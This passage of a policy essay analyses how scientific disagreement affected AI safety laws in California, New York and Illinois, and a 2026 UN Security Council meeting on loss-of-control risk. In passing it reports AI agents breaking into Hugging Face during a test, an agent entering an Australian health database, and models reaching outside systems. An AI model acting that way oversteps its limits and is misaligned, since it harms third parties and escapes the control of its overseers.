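In August 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a letter calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun wrote online that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few deluded think tanks.

Andrew Ng argued that governments should regulate the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer can't prevent every bad use. Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She also thought the shutdown requirement would scare off programmers and academics who build on open models. Bengio defended the bill in the same magazine. Wiener responded to such objections by saying that the shutdown requirement applied only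 to copies under the developer's control.

Of these objections, only LeCun's depends on the danger being imaginary. Someone could share all of Hinton's fears and still agree with Li that the bill put liability in the wrong place. Ng's comparison has become less convincing since July 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, when no customer had put them to use.

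The scientists' disagreement did little to deter legislators. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 in August, after LeCun, Ng and Li had all attacked the bill.

Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, who represented San Francisco in Congress, was the clearest example of a politician citing a scientific opponent of the bill. In a statement against the bill that August, she cited Li, whom she called one of the world's leading thinkers on AI. Pelosi had no vote in the state legislature, but she was among the most powerful Democrats in California, and the governor was also a Democrat. She also cited colleagues in Congress, so Li may have persuaded her or only supported a view she already held.

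### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a risky setting or for important decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

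Newsom named no scientist in the message. His complaint about risky settings resembles Ng's argument, but his first objection, that small models may also be dangerous, is hard to reconcile with LeCun's position because it is a reason to regulate more models. He also wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which he would have had no reason to write if he had accepted LeCun's opinion of the risk.

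Newsom had economic reasons for a veto and mentioned one, writing that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Twelve days earlier, at a business conference, he had said he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. Li and LeCun shared that worry, but so did Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had money at stake. Several Democrats in Congress had also asked him to veto the bill. Newsom signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills that month, on subjects such as deepfakes, so he wasn't opposed to regulating AI in general.

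On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and two other scholars would help the state develop safeguards for AI. Li had recently founded World Labs, a company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The appointment let Newsom veto the bill without appearing to oppose AI safety, so Li's opposition to the bill was useful to him whether or not it had changed his mind.

The scientists' disagreement therefore made Newsom's veto easier to defend and may have given him one of his arguments. Nobody outside his office can say whether he would have signed the bill if the scientists had agreed. Records of his private meetings and his staff's memos would help answer that. Lobbying disclosures would help less, because they show who paid to influence the state but not which arguments worked.

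### Why narrower laws passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. In their June 2025 report, Li and her colleagues had warned that without proper safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm. They recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener used these ideas in the new bill. When Newsom signed it, Li and her two co-leaders praised it for moving toward the principles in their report.

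New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with support from Hinton and Bengio. The original bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law.

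| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Hire an independent auditor | Every year | No | No |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of training cost | $1 million | $1 million |
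| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The laws that passed require much less of companies. The main duties in both laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. By then, the leading developers were also publishing their own safety plans. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a positive step.

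The narrower laws also made the laureates' disagreement less relevant. Under one common legal test, a developer fails to take reasonable care if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion disaster. An expert who put the chance of the disaster at 5% would value the safeguard at $50 million and consider a developer careless for omitting it, while one who put the chance at 0.01% would value it at $100,000 and consider it a waste. A court might have had to choose between these estimates under SB 1047, but SB 53 requires a company to publish its plan and report its accidents whichever estimate is right.

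Companies fought SB 53 less than SB 1047 partly because it required less of them, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bills' content from the effect of lobbying. Expert opinion made a difference through Li, who opposed SB 1047 and helped shape SB 53. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagreed as much in 2025 as in 2024, so their split can't by itself explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law.

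Illinois is a partial exception to the pattern of weaker duties. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315, signed that July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California had dropped this duty after the veto, but Illinois adopted it, with audits beginning in 2028, even though LeCun and Ng had not changed their minds. A possible reason is that Illinois, unlike California, has no leading AI company that its governor must fear losing. Legislators may also have found audits easier to accept once two other states had passed the rest of the package. Interviews with the bill's sponsors and the companies' lobbyists would be the best way to test these explanations.

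### What the Security Council heard

The UN Security Council met on September 23, 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Hugging Face attack was one of several reasons for concern. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organizations' real systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

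Bengio, who spoke first, said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Under his proposal, developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to release. They would need a license, as drug makers and nuclear plant operators do, and liability insurance. They would also have to monitor and report every security incident, using a common definition of the term.

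He rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. He told the Council, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," but added that nobody should count on them to do so.

Bengio's proposal goes beyond SB 1047 because it would require proof of safety before training starts and leave the judgment to independent experts rather than the developer. The result would depend on who chose those experts, since a panel that thought like LeCun would approve models that a panel chosen by Hinton would reject. Aviation regulators have less of this problem because engineers agree on most of the tests an aircraft must pass.

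Compulsory insurance would make insurers put a price on the disputed risk. For a policy covering a $10 billion loss, an insurer who put the yearly chance at 1% would have to charge at least $100 million a year, while one who put it at 0.01% could charge little more than $1 million. Insurers lose money when they are wrong, so they have a better incentive than professors to estimate the risk accurately. But nobody could collect on a policy against extinction, so premiums would reflect only smaller disasters.

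Altman and Amodei also asked for government action. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another of new threats. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports his argument that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

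Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted countries to be able to check one another's promises, to test models against shared standards and to notify one another of serious incidents. His proposal was more modest than Bengio's, since in the reported remarks he did not ask for licenses or for proof of safety before training.

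The fourth speaker, Hugging Face head Clément Delangue, came closest to LeCun's position, although his company was the victim of the July attack. He warned against science-fiction imagery and frightening stories about AI. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and recommended open-source tools to spread control. But he also wanted companies to publish complete records of what their agents do. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* ("Security Council discusses responses to AI development and security risks"; 尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that all four speakers agreed that rapid progress in AI creates risks and regulatory challenges.

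### How governments answered

The United States rejected new international controls, although none of the four speakers had called the danger imaginary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. He offered to share AI's benefits with allies instead.

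Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the companies' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. He wanted countries to write common rules through the United Nations, and said that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks.

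China's position was more mixed. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and warned against forcing countries to take sides. He supported open-source models and wanted technology companies to accept public regulation, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Like LeCun, China supports open models, but it has its own reason to do so, since Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Open models would be hard to reconcile with Bengio's plan for licenses.

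Russia wanted people to keep control of AI but thought each country should decide how, and that any international discussion should proceed by consensus.

Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a binding resolution, as the Soviet Union could with the Baruch Plan in 1946. Britain and France needed American, Chinese and Russian consent to pass one. They could still act with other willing countries, and interest was growing. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of the 194 statements in that week's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier.

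### Trump, Bessent and the missing dissenters

On September 14, before the Council met, President Trump wrote a series of posts calling fears about AI a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy" against America. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Liptak reported in *Trump calls concerns about AI running wild a 'HOAX'* (2026) that Trump considered staying ahead of China a higher priority than public concern about AI's possible harms. On September 22 he told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

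Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took the companies' warnings more seriously but left the solution to them. He said AI companies wanted the government to protect them from liability, but that it would not do so and they "can slow down any time they want to". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him asking why a company whose employees see a 10% chance of extinction should expect the government to take on its liability. Pringle describes Amodei as asking for legally binding safety standards. These differ from a liability shield, although a company that meets an official standard often finds it easier to defend itself in court.

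Bessent and Bengio agree that companies can slow down and should pay for the damage they cause. Bengio wants laws because he doubts companies will slow down voluntarily, while Bessent treats their ability to slow down as a reason for the government not to force them to. Bessent's argument doesn't depend on LeCun's view of the risk. He argued against the companies using an estimate from the side worried about catastrophe.

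News reports of the Council meeting quote no official who cited LeCun or any other scientist who dismisses the danger. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), an account of Trump's posts, doesn't name such a scientist either. The allies it mentions are Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who took a call from Trump on stage, and David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI. Sacks attacked the motives of the people giving the warnings, blaming a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports his suggestion that somebody had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Officials who think the warnings are a plot have a reason to ignore the experts altogether, so they don't need a rival scientific opinion.

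The United States also opposed global rules before the warnings of September 2026. A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that an under secretary of state urged governments in a June 2026 speech to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity".

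LeCun and Fei-Fei Li briefed an earlier Council meeting on AI in December 2024. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the session, which Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* summarizes. President Biden's government had by then ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, even though LeCun and Ng had spent more than a year calling the fears exaggerated. Trump canceled that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, although the scientists were as divided as they had been in December.

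So competition with China, Trump's hostility to international bodies and his alliance with technology investors explain American policy better than LeCun's dissent does. LeCun may still have had an indirect influence. His interview with Forlini appeared eight days after the Council met, too late to affect the meeting, but he had been telling Silicon Valley much the same thing for years. That may have made it easier for Trump's advisers in Silicon Valley to call the fears manufactured. Their private briefings to the president could show whether they relied on LeCun's arguments, but the briefings are not public.

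A unanimous warning might also have made little difference. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. By late September, Trump had heard appeals for restraint from company heads he could not easily dismiss as ignorant of the technology. He asked why they would want rules that could cripple their own companies.

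### Hinton in Dublin and the warning system with China

Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* ("Nobel Prize-winning professor warns"), reported on November 13 that Hinton would address European leaders that day at an informal meeting on AI in Dublin. Hinton had been telling people that they might have ten years before AI became more intelligent than they are, but he now said that lectures by Paul Christiano had frightened him. Christiano, a safety researcher, thought it might happen within 18 months.

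Europe was a more receptive audience than Washington. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. European governments passed it while the laureates were disagreeing in public, which is further evidence that divided experts need not prevent legislation. The article appeared before Hinton was due to speak, so it can't show whether he persuaded anyone. Minutes of the meeting, or a later change in a government's position, would be better evidence.

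The United States has moved toward one of the measures that Bengio, Altman and Amodei all requested. In September, Bessent discussed rogue AI agents and AI-assisted attacks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 3 that the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Trump had said the week before that he did not want a safety deal with China. Five days after the report, the Center on International Cooperation already called the arrangement a "narrow US–China deal".

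SB 53 and the RAISE Act also include incident reporting. People on both sides of the laureates' dispute can accept it, just as they could accept the record of containment failures that scientists proposed that October. Federal officials have reason to want the reports whether or not they agree with Hinton's 10% estimate, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in Shanghai could reach American hospitals the same day.
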